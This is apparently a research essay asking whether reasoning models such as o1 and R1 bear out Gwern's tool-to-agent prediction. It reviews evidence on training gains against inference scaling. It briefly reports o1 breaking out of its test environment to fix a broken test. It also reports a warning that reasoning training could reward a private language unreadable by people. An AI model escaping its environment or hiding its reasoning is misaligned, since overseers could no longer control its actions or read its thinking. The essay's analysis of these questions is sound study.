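### Changes to the recipe by late 2026

R1's openness made it a common starting point for other researchers, one of whom said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that it had been "quite influential". Much of the later work kept the basic design, in which the model makes a group of attempts and each is scored automatically, but corrected the formula. By November 2026, Dr. GRPO was standard enough that *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, listed it among several named variants that each change one or two terms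 of GRPO.

Another variant in the guide is RLOO, or REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. For the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, it gives the successful answer an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1 and each failure 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33. Dr. GRPO gives +0.75 and −0.25. RLOO's advantages are Dr. GRPO's multiplied by a constant 4/3, so both methods push the model in the same direction, and developers can offset the difference by adjusting the size of each update.

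The guide also describes a recurring practical failure in which every answer in a group gets the same mark. This happens more often as models improve, because they begin to get every attempt right on questions they used to get right only some of the time. Developers then need harder problems with answers that a program can still check. Training can also be extended to tools. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, but Guo and colleagues expected to fix this in the next version because a suitable training environment would not be hard to build.

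Removing the length bias makes growth in answer length easier to interpret in later models than in R1-Zero. If answers still grow longer when the objective doesn't reduce the penalty for long wrong answers, the growth is more likely to reflect a benefit from further reasoning. But neither Dr. GRPO nor RLOO penalizes the use of more tokens, so a model trained with either still has no direct incentive to stop once it has a correct answer, unless its developers add one to the reward.

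## The case that reasoning models confirm the prediction

Gwern explains in a footnote that a network with adaptive computation needs a penalty on each further step, because a network that learns only to avoid errors will spend as much time as possible on every problem. The right penalty depends on the price of processors and on how much people value a better answer. R1-Zero had no such penalty, and its answers kept getting longer, as Gwern's explanation would suggest, although the length bias in GRPO may explain part of the growth.

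The case that reasoning models confirm the prediction rests on resemblances like this one and on the size of the improvement that came with them.

### Matches with the list of internal actions

Reasoning models match the prediction most closely in how much computation they use. Gwern expected networks to use more computation on harder problems, and R1 reasons far longer on hard questions than on easy ones. Before o1, people usually got a longer chain of thought by asking for one in the prompt. Gwern approvingly quotes Google's Jeff Dean, who advised engineers to use learning wherever a program relies on a rule of thumb or leaves a performance setting to the user. The training of o1 and R1 applied that advice to the length of reasoning.

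Gwern's list also includes control over intermediate states. Some of the essay's examples are networks that learn which parts of their history to keep and for how long. Others have an external memory that they fill from scratch for each problem. A chain of thought works much like this external memory.

An ordinary model told to reason step by step also writes notes, but nobody has trained it to write notes that help it. *o1 is a bad idea*, a LessWrong post from the months after o1's release, points out that o1's training rewards any pattern of text that leads to better answers. That includes sound reasoning, but also subtle ways for the model to prompt itself, and in principle even a private language. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is a mild example, since nothing in its reward favoured text that people could read easily. The post warns about safety and doesn't argue that tools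 become agents, but it identifies how these models differ from ordinary ones, which is that they learned to use their notes to get a result.

DeepSeek rewarded its model for writing programs that pass their tests. This also matches Gwern's essay, which mentions program writing as one use for rewarding a network's whole output. Researchers were already training networks this way when Gwern wrote the essay, so the match is weak evidence of foresight.

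Much of the list has no counterpart in R1. DeepSeek's engineers themselves chose the size of the network, the training settings and the collection of problems. The list also covers nearly every stage of machine learning, so it was likely to match something in whatever method succeeded next. The number of matches therefore matters less than how specific they are.

### Learning from its own attempts

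Gwern classes choosing training data as an action in training, separate from actions inside a computation. R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, but unlike an active learner, it did not select the examples it would learn most from. It affected its training data only through what it wrote.

Even this limited influence can matter a great deal on long problems, and Gwern uses Go to illustrate why. Programs that learn only from human games can respond badly to certain hopeless strategies, because people avoid these strategies and so the games contain no examples of how to answer them. Once such a program is in an unfamiliar position, its next move is likely to be poor too. A program that plays its own games reaches these positions and learns how to play them.

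The cost of not being able to recover grows with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each of T steps with a small probability ε, and a mistake spoils every step after it. A mistake at step t then spoils T − t further steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about

ε × [(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1] ≈ εT²/2.

If the model can instead recover within k steps, it loses only about εkT steps on average. With ε = 0.001 and k = 5, a 100-step task loses about 5 steps without recovery and 0.5 with it. A 200-step task loses about 20 steps without recovery and 1 with it.

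Chains of thought run to thousands of tokens, so the ability to recover from mistakes is very useful. Moments of doubt would teach a model to recover, but DeepSeek thought human solutions left them out, whereas a model that learns from its own attempts is exposed to many of its own mistakes. This is probably the best argument for connecting R1-Zero with Gwern's claim about learning. It may also explain why smaller models did so well by imitating R1, since R1's transcripts contain errors and corrections that a textbook would omit.

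In January 2025 Gwern described a larger version of the same loop in a comment that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Gwern argued that much of the purpose of a model like o1 is to generate training data for the next model, and that serving customers matters less. When o1 reaches the right answer after several false starts, its developers can cut the false starts and train a successor on what remains. The successor then finds the solution more directly and can work on harder problems.

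Gwern Branwen's model for this was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. In his *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* in August 2024, shortly before o1 came out, he recalled that DeepMind could remove more and more of AlphaZero's tree search as its networks improved, because the networks had learned what the search used to find. DeepSeek's third training stage for R1 follows a similar pattern. Jack Clark of Anthropic thought the most surprising part of R1 was how few samples of its reasoning were needed to train other models to reason.

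In this larger loop, though, the company decides which transcripts to keep and how to edit them. The training process as a whole has become more selective about its data, but the model has gained little control over the selection.

Gwern also added a caveat after the comment had attracted a lot of excitement. Until there was evidence that o1-style training helped with tasks very different from those it trained on, it might turn out like reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In that case, it would surprise everyone by raising benchmark scores once, and progress would then return to its usual rate.

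### How large the gain was

In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated how much extra training an ordinary model would have needed to match an early reasoning model, a figure it calls the compute-equivalent gain. For a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating each model's benchmark score to the computation used in its initial training. It then found the point on the curve matching the reasoning model's score. The gain is the computation at that point divided by the computation used to train the ordinary model.

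In its simplest form, the curve is

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b log₁₀ C))),

where s is the score as a fraction, C is the training computation, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. If the ordinary model lies on the curve with score s₀ and the reasoning model scores s₁, the gain is

10^[(L(s₁) − L(s₀)) / b], where L(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)).

In an invented example, the score rises from 50 to 75 per cent, so the difference in L is about 1.10. The gain is tenfold if b is 1.1, about 24-fold if b is 0.8, and about fivefold if b is 1.5. Epoch AI had only a few models to fit each curve, so its estimates are sensitive to b in the same way.

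The gain of o1 over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI also estimated the gain on the hardest MATH problems and a mock version of AIME, and between two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the cost of training the OpenAI models, so a tenfold gain is very large. Epoch AI thought the gain on these benchmarks was plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

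The figure could be wrong for several reasons. Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. For example, it treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Some test questions may have been in the training data. Other improvements in training methods affect the fitted curve, which could make the gain look smaller than it was.

A more basic problem with Gwern's capability claim is that the calculation counts the computation used in training but not the computation the model uses to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off, and turning it on multiplied that number by another 10 to 20. A tenfold gain in training is therefore not a tenfold gain from the same total computation.

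The two Claude models allow a rough division of the gain, because the same Claude 3.7 Sonnet model can run with extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Their contributions multiply, so an equal split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

Scores rose by more than five percentage points on most benchmarks and showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth, including a test of creative writing and one of identifying where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suspected that training helps most where a program can check the answer, but it noted exceptions, including a test of open-ended creative answers on which reasoning models did well.

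### A steeper trend after 2024

Some of the early excitement had faded by the second half of 2025. Wiblin (2026) recounts that forecasts of when AI would transform the world moved earlier after o1 and o3, then later than they had been before reasoning models existed. Gwern's caveat about a one-time gain is consistent with that decline in excitement.

The caveat can be tested, because a lasting change would make the line on a graph of progress steeper, whereas a one-time gain would only raise it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a lasting change in four measures: a general index of capability, a combination of several mathematics tests, METR's time horizon, and scores on WeirdML. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems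 that models solve by writing code.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, used it to predict the next six months, then added another data point and repeated. On the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the slope means that the length of task a model can manage doubles in half the time.

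This is good evidence against a one-time gain, at least in mathematics and programming, where the three measures are concentrated. It also fits Gwern's forecast, near the end of his essay, that agents will eventually perform better and that "the gap probably grows as GPUs & datasets get bigger". However, the gap may have grown partly because the leading companies had less reason to put their best ideas into non-reasoning models once reasoning models had succeeded.

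Epoch AI also cautions that developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write reasoning tokens, and companies used more computation for each answer, all within a few months of each other. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well as the two lines. The study therefore shows that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived, but it doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

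WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models taking the test get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers had been training them for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change in the trend would have been hard to detect. Even so, the result bears on Gwern's condition that training should help with tasks unlike those in training, and WeirdML showed no sign of such help.

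The limit to easily checked subjects was foreseeable. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, from early 2025, argued that reinforcement learning would mainly produce AI that is superhuman at abstract problems whose answers are easy to check. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, which fits that forecast well. These proofs fit Gwern's broader view, that every sufficiently hard problem becomes a reinforcement learning problem, only as far as developers can find a reward for each problem.

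### Who says that tools became agents

Few writers have said outright that reasoning models confirm the prediction. Before reasoning models existed, one contributor to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* was tempted to call the debate a draw, because language models had turned out far more general than Karnofsky's side expected and far less agentic than the other side expected. Another contributor promised to admit to having been very wrong if the best systems were still basically autocomplete five years later and nobody had deliberately held agents back. Models were completing long series of actions on their own well before the five years were up.

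The clearest statement of this case is *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that as developers train AIs to be more effective, "they tend to get more driven, and will tend to behave ..." One of its examples is o1 breaking out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Yudkowsky was part of the original debate, having argued against Karnofsky in 2012.

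That verdict covers only actions in the world, though, not a model's control over its own reasoning. The page's second reason why AIs are becoming agents is that companies build them on purpose because users and investors want them. This supports Gwern's economic argument but makes the first reason harder to test, since a model may behave like an agent either because effective training tends to produce agents or because its developers set out to make one.

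Lin's *From reasoning to agentic thinking* presents reasoning and agentic thinking as successive stages. Lin says that work in early 2025 was mostly about getting models to use more computation before they answered, and that the next step is "thinking in order to act", with plans that change in response to what happens. This is closer to Gwern's expansion claim than to a finding that reasoning models are already agents.

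Gwern has been more reserved, giving no verdict on o1 or R1 in the version of the essay online in September 2026. The January 2025 comment is about how to make better models and does not cover tools or agents.

### The rival prediction

Other people predicted the success of reasoning models without any theory about agents. Aidan McLaughlin predicted in a 2024 essay that developers could get models to think for longer instead of building bigger ones. He later wrote that o1 and its relatives "prove what I predicted", though he also thought they were bad at the problems that matter most. O1's success was about as likely under his theory as under Gwern's, so it is weak evidence for either theory over the other.

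*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that OpenAI attributes most of the improvement across its o-series to longer chains of thought, which lends McLaughlin some support. Gwern Branwen also holds a version of the rival theory. In the 2024 interview, Branwen described all intelligence as a search through possible programs, and greater intelligence as having the computing power to search more of them for longer. Because Branwen holds both theories, a correct prediction would not show which one explains the result.

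The best reply is that extra computation helps little unless something directs it well. Gwern used chess to make this point in the comment on o1. A computer can easily examine more positions each second than the handful a grandmaster considers. If that were enough, programs would have solved chess in the 1960s, but the difficulty was always choosing the right positions to examine.

A program can search much further ahead if it has learned which options to consider. Suppose every step of a problem offers ten options. A program that tries them all can look six steps ahead with a million attempts, since 10⁶ is a million, and ten times as much computation adds only one more step. If training teaches it to consider only the two most promising options at each step, a million attempts reach almost 20 steps ahead, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and ten times as much computation adds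 about three more steps.

According to this reply, McLaughlin was right that thinking for longer would help, and Gwern's theory explains why it helped when it did. The form of the success also favours Gwern, because someone who expected only that search would help had no particular reason to expect the model to run the search itself, rather than an outside program working through a tree of possibilities. DeepSeek tried such a program but abandoned it for a single chain of thought that the model directs.

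Epoch AI divides the gains evenly between training and longer thinking. This is the best quantitative evidence for the reply, since it suggests that training contributed about a factor of three before extended thinking was turned on. But the model was already writing two to three times as many tokens by then, so the share credited to training includes some effect of extra computation. The philosopher Toby Ord has since attributed most of the gains to longer thinking.

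## The case that the gains come from more computation

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published in October 2025, Ord used the same data from which Epoch AI had estimated an even split between training and longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote extra tokens even without extended thinking. Epoch AI mentioned these tokens as a reason to doubt its estimate, while Ord included them in the calculation.

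Ord was concerned about cost. A developer pays to train a model once but pays for its reasoning every time someone asks a question. Ord notes that the major AI companies were already starting to spend more on serving their models than on training them. If each answer needs ten or a hundred times as much computation, their costs rise steeply, and they rise further with each new customer.

### Comparing scores at equal length

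Ord plotted benchmark scores against the number of tokens each model generated, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one point for each thinking budget, and these points lie close to a straight line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord treats as the base model, following Epoch AI, is a single point slightly below that line. The vertical gap between that point and the line is the gain from training, because it compares the two models at the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from generating more tokens.

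Let the line for the trained model be f(n) = a + b log₁₀ n, where n is the number of tokens. If the base model scores s₀ with n₀ tokens, and the trained model uses n₁ tokens at its longest setting, then

training gain = f(n₀) − s₀,

gain from longer reasoning = f(n₁) − f(n₀) = b log₁₀(n₁/n₀).

The results, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Benchmark | Training gain | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
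|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the trained model's chains of thought were up to 30 times as long as the base model's answers. Since log₁₀ 30 is about 1.48, a gain of 28 points means each tenfold increase in length added about 19 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens without extended thinking, which at that rate would add 6 to 9 points, at least as much as the whole training gain. This helps explain why Epoch AI attributed a larger share of the gain to training.

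Ord's estimate depends on a guess about which model was the base. If Anthropic made other improvements to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 6 points include their effect too, and reasoning training accounts for even less of the gain at equal length. The straight line is also an approximation, since scores can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent. The approximation matters most on the mock AIME, where some scores are close to the limit. The gain from training was still well below the gain from longer reasoning with every S-shaped curve Ord fitted instead.

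Another weakness is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wordier than its predecessor at every setting, so its score at the base model's length had to be extrapolated from the line. The method also needs a reasoning model whose base is public, so Ord had only one pair of models, from one company. Training gains were as small as 4 points, so I would not trust the exact percentages, but on two of the three tests the imbalance is too large for a modest error in the line to reverse it.

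### What o1's curves imply about cost

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, explains that a straight line on this kind of chart can look more impressive than it is, because each equal step up in score multiplies the cost by the same factor. The most extreme example was o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people. The most expensive version of o3 scored 88 per cent at about $3,000 per task, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. Ord expected computing costs to fall about fourfold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold gap would take five years to close.

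Later in October 2025, Ord compared the two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but he could still measure the distances and found that each chart covered roughly a hundredfold increase in computation. Accuracy on AIME rose from about 20 to about 80 per cent with a hundred times as much test-time compute, but only from about 33 to about 66 per cent with a hundred times as much reinforcement learning.

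Accuracy rose 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in test-time compute and 16.5 for each tenfold increase in training compute. Ord rounded the second figure to 15, half the first, so by his estimate training needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same improvement. Going from 20 to 80 per cent by training alone would then take about 10,000 times as much training compute, or about 4,300 times without the rounding. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this pattern, with accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

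Expanding reinforcement learning was nevertheless a more efficient way to improve models at first than lengthening their answers, because it started so small. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much computation as the initial training on text. Increasing it tenfold raises the total computation for training from 1.01 to 1.10 units, or about 9 per cent. On Ord's slopes, this improves the model as much as tripling the length of every answer. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as the initial training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for initial training.

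The choice between more training and more tokens per answer depends on how much people use the model. If a company spends R on reinforcement learning and D on answering questions, ten times as much training costs an extra 9R, and three times as many tokens cost an extra 2D. The extra training is cheaper when R is less than two-ninths of D. A company can therefore justify much more training for a popular model than for a little-used one, even if training has the flatter curve.

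However, the two curves do not separate the effect of training from the effect of answer length. If o1's answers grew longer during reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero's did, its training curve includes the benefit of longer answers. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports such joint growth in competitive programming, where accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of reasoning tokens as training went on. The test-time curve also depends on training, because it comes from a model that had already learned to reason. An untrained model might not have benefited from the extra tokens.

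### The missing experiment

The same difficulty affects Ord's comparison of the Claude models. The two changes, training and length, give four possible combinations. The table gives the MATH results in points above the base model's ordinary score.

| | Usual length | 30 times the length |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | Unknown |
| Trained model | 6 | 34 |

The unknown cell is the gain, x, of a base model that uses thirty times as many tokens. If x is 28, the extra tokens add 28 points for either model and training adds 6 points at either length, so the gains come mostly from more computation. If x is 0, the extra tokens add nothing without training, and all 34 points depend on training.

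Ord's three known cells fit both possibilities. He gets a small figure for training because he adds training first, while the answers are still short, and length second. Someone who added length first would credit training with 34 − x points. Averaging the two orders, a common way to divide a joint gain, gives training

(6 + 34 − x) / 2 = 20 − x/2.

Training then accounts for 18 per cent of the improvement if x is 28 and 59 per cent if x is 0. Training's share would be higher still if the base model did worse the longer its answers were. This is possible, since DeepSeek's first small models gained little from their longer answers.

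Ord writes that reinforcement learning teaches the model to use much longer chains of thought productively. He does not claim that the extra tokens would have helped a model without this training. He attributes the benefit to longer reasoning because that is the source of the cost. This is right for a company's accounts, but in judging Gwern's prediction the benefit should be attributed to the training, since learning to use more computation well is a large part of what Gwern meant by agency over computation.

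The capability claim is about what models achieve with the same resources, so each column of the table is a separate test of it. With short answers, the trained model has modest leads of 6 points on MATH, 9 on GPQA Diamond and 4 on the mock AIME. With long answers, its lead on MATH is 34 − x, which could be anywhere from 6 to 34 points. Most of the evidence that could confirm or refute the claim would therefore come from the table's empty cell, a result nobody had measured for these models.

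Filling it is hard because a base model normally stops when it has finished its answer, so an experimenter has to add computation some other way. They could add "wait" whenever the model is about to stop, take a majority vote over thirty short answers, or run a programmed search. Each method gives a different x, and a fair test of Gwern's claim would use the best of them.

Repeated sampling shows that x need not be zero. Forethought's essay describes experiments in which researchers ran ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. The models' success rates also rose in a nearly straight line between about 20 and 80 per cent. Ord could not tell o1 from repeated sampling by the shape of the chart alone, though he guessed that o1 was doing better. However, the comparison makes the ordinary models look better than they are, because something outside the model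 had to pick out the correct answer. One recent experiment is evidence against the case for computation. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that inserting "Wait" into a base model's output by fixed rules lowered its score, while using a trained model's choice for about 4 per cent of tokens recovered most of the gain from training and nearly doubled the length of the output.

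The slope of the line is also evidence, because the line should become steeper if training narrows the options a model considers. Forethought's essay gives the example of alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its decision. This halves the exponent in the amount of computation needed to look ahead, and so doubles the slope. A training method that only reduced the computation for every answer by a constant factor would shift the line to the left without changing its slope.

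The evidence on slopes is thin. Ord thinks more reinforcement learning would move the line up or to the left, but that results on ARC-AGI suggest the slope usually stays the same. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* found that two changes to the training method improved the relation between tokens and accuracy, so the line isn't fixed. But Ord compares successive reasoning models, and the slope that matters most here is the base model's, which can't be estimated from a single point.

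### Larger tasks and the cost of human work

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* challenges the idea that recent progress depends on unsustainable spending. A software engineer costs eight times as much for eight hours of work as for one, but that doesn't mean the longer job was done by brute force. Similarly, larger tasks take an AI system more tokens because they involve more work. Redwood therefore measures the system's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task.

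For example, suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour. If an older model does a one-hour task for $4 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $32, the cost per task has risen eightfold but is still about 3 per cent of the human cost. Redwood would call that a more capable model. It would call it inference scaling only if the successor spent, say, $500 on the longer task, more than half of the engineer's $960.

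Redwood expects each model's cost to grow in proportion to task length, as a person's does, up to some length. Beyond that, it expects each further improvement to need more and more computation. A better model stays proportional up to longer tasks. Redwood suspects, but has not measured, that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, and it says the charts illustrating its argument use invented data. It also grants that some advances came from spending more relative to the cost of human work, probably including the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

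Ord had already tried to measure the same thing in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. He used a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon grew with the money spent on a task, and divided the money by the time horizon to get an hourly rate. At their cheapest, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the limit of their abilities they cost far more, at about $13 an hour for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 for o3.

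Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord considered moderate evidence that part of METR's trend came from higher spending. He warned that the prices for OpenAI's newer models were estimates based on o1, an expensive model, and might be several times too high.

METR's records of individual runs, which include more recent models, support Redwood's conclusion. Multiplying the tokens in each run by the model's list price gives the cost of each completed task. For tasks near a model's 50 per cent time horizon, current leading models cost about 3 per cent of what a person would, and this fraction did not rise as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no cap.

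The results differ so much because Ord's chart gives the maximum budget per task, not the amount a typical task used. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range on METR's chart. The budget has to be that large because it must also cover much longer tasks, where successes help raise the estimated horizon. Dividing that budget by the shorter time horizon makes the hourly rate look too high.

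The lower figures are also biased, since the long tasks that a model completes are probably the ones it can do cheaply. Counting failed attempts raises the typical cost considerably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but changes it little for most other models. On balance, the run-by-run data are the better guide to what people pay for completed work, and they don't show AI labour getting more expensive relative to human labour.

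Redwood's reply doesn't affect Ord's first result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same mathematics questions, so larger tasks cannot explain why one used up to thirty times as many tokens as the other. When reasoning models arrived, the computation used for a given problem did increase greatly, but METR's data count against the further claim that each later advance required a similar increase.

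### Turning long reasoning into training data

Ord's point that developers pay for long reasoning at every use has an exception. If a developer trains a new model on the successful answers, as Gwern described for o1, the cost of the original reasoning is spread over all the new model's users, like any other training cost. For example, according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 was trained partly on the output of a version of R1 built on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5.

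If a base model has learned from a reasoning model's answers, its score already includes part of the benefit of reinforcement learning, so the gap between it and a reasoning model understates what reasoning training has achieved. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3's training history as one reason why a gain for R1 would be hard to interpret.

Distillation does not automatically make answers shorter, because a model trained to imitate R1's full transcripts learns their length as well as their method. To save tokens, the developer has to remove the false starts from the transcripts or train the model to give the result without the working. Even then, the saving applies only to the kinds of problem the transcripts cover, and a harder problem may need long reasoning again.

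Prices have fallen quickly enough to make this exception matter. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined Epoch AI's benchmark results with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models with the best score for their price, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. At that rate, it takes about one and a half to two years for a model thirty times as expensive as its rivals to become as cheap as they were at the start.

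It is unclear how much of this is due to distillation. Competition and cheaper hardware also reduced prices, and after allowing for both, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved about threefold a year. Prices fell fastest for the best models, by a factor of 31 a year in the highest-scoring group on GPQA Diamond, compared with 1.7 in the lowest. The researchers suggest distillation as one reason for this difference. Another possible reason is the spread of designs that activate only part of the network for each token.

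Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. A customer who always wants the best model therefore has to pay more each year, even though last year's performance has become cheap. Ord's warning about recurring costs applies mainly to the best models, whose long reasoning still produces answers that no cheaper model can give.

### Comparisons across many models

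Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress on benchmarks went with higher spending per answer. They fitted two equations to the models with the best combinations of score and price:

L(score) = α + βt,

L(score) = α′ + β′t + γ log(price),

where L is the same function as in Epoch AI's estimate, t is time, and price is the cost of running the whole benchmark. The first slope, β, is the ordinary rate of progress, and β′ is the rate at a fixed price. The share of progress that goes with higher spending is therefore 1 − β′/β.

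Holding price fixed lowered the rate of progress on GPQA Diamond from 1.30 to 0.68, so about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. The rate fell by about 15 per cent on the mock AIME, from 2.6 to 2.2, and by about 19 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, from 1.1 to 0.89. The SWE-bench Verified figure is very uncertain because it rests on 13 data points.

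This reverses the order of Ord's results, in which longer reasoning supplied the largest share of the gain on the mock AIME and the smallest on GPQA Diamond. Both findings can be right, because Ord measured a single step from one model to its successor, when the number of tokens jumped. Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over a year and a half, during which developers learned to get high mathematics scores from much cheaper models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming benefited from reinforcement learning that does not directly raise the cost of an answer.

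However, a model could improve at a fixed price without better control over its reasoning. When hardware becomes cheaper, the same money buys more tokens, so the model can think for longer. Measuring progress at a fixed number of tokens avoids this problem.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared successive models at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their main experiment used three models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model worked on the same tasks with the same tools and the same limits, which ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. Ord had called a comparison between generations of reasoning models the most important next step, and this experiment partly provides one.

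The researchers divided the improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. They measured all three on the main experiment's five benchmarks and on a set of cybersecurity tasks for which they already had results from a wider range of models. Newer models had greater reach on all six sets of tasks and were more reliable on five. They used significantly fewer tokens on four, but not on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert questions, or on FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems.

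Newer models also gained more from high token limits. Raising the limit on FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average, and the two oldest models stopped improving sooner than most of the later ones. FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems, so its figures are rough, but newer models also solved harder cybersecurity tasks. Successive models did not perform about equally well with the same limit, as they should have if the gains came only from using more tokens.

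These results count against the strongest version of the case for computation, in which performance depends mainly on the token budget and little on the model. They also conflict with Ord's expectation, in October 2025, that the easy gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over and that progress would depend increasingly on longer reasoning. They are weaker evidence for Gwern's argument. All the models that McFadyen and colleagues compared had already had reasoning training, and each new one may also have had better data or a larger network. An improvement with the same number of tokens could as easily come from knowing more mathematics as from deciding better what to compute next.

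## The case that training only brings out what the base model could already do

A base model and the reasoning model trained from it have the same size and design and were pretrained on the same text, so comparing them avoids the main weakness of comparing one commercial model with its successor. Yue, Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025). The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally solved at least as many problems when given a hundred attempts or more. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, but had not taught them new ways to reason.

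### Counting the problems a model can ever solve

The comparison uses pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts. Drawing exactly k answers to each problem would give a noisy result, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain no correct answer. For example, if one of four answers is right, three of the six possible pairs lack it, so pass@2 is 0.5. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

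A trained model can do far better than its base model at k = 1 and still do worse at large k. Suppose the trained model always solves 70 per cent of problems and never solves the rest, while the base model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The trained model scores 70 per cent at every k. The base model scores 1 per cent at k = 1, catches up at about k = 120, and reaches 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92 per cent, at k = 256. The base model would make a poor assistant, but it can sometimes solve problems that the trained model never will.

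For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mostly tested published models that other groups had trained with GRPO, starting from Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. The largest k was 128 on most of the easier sets and 1,024 on the AIME problems. As k increased, the base models overtook the trained ones on all six benchmarks. On the quantitative Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern was the same for programming problems and for mathematics problems with pictures.

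Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion Qwen model themselves on olympiad-level problems and tested it at intervals.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

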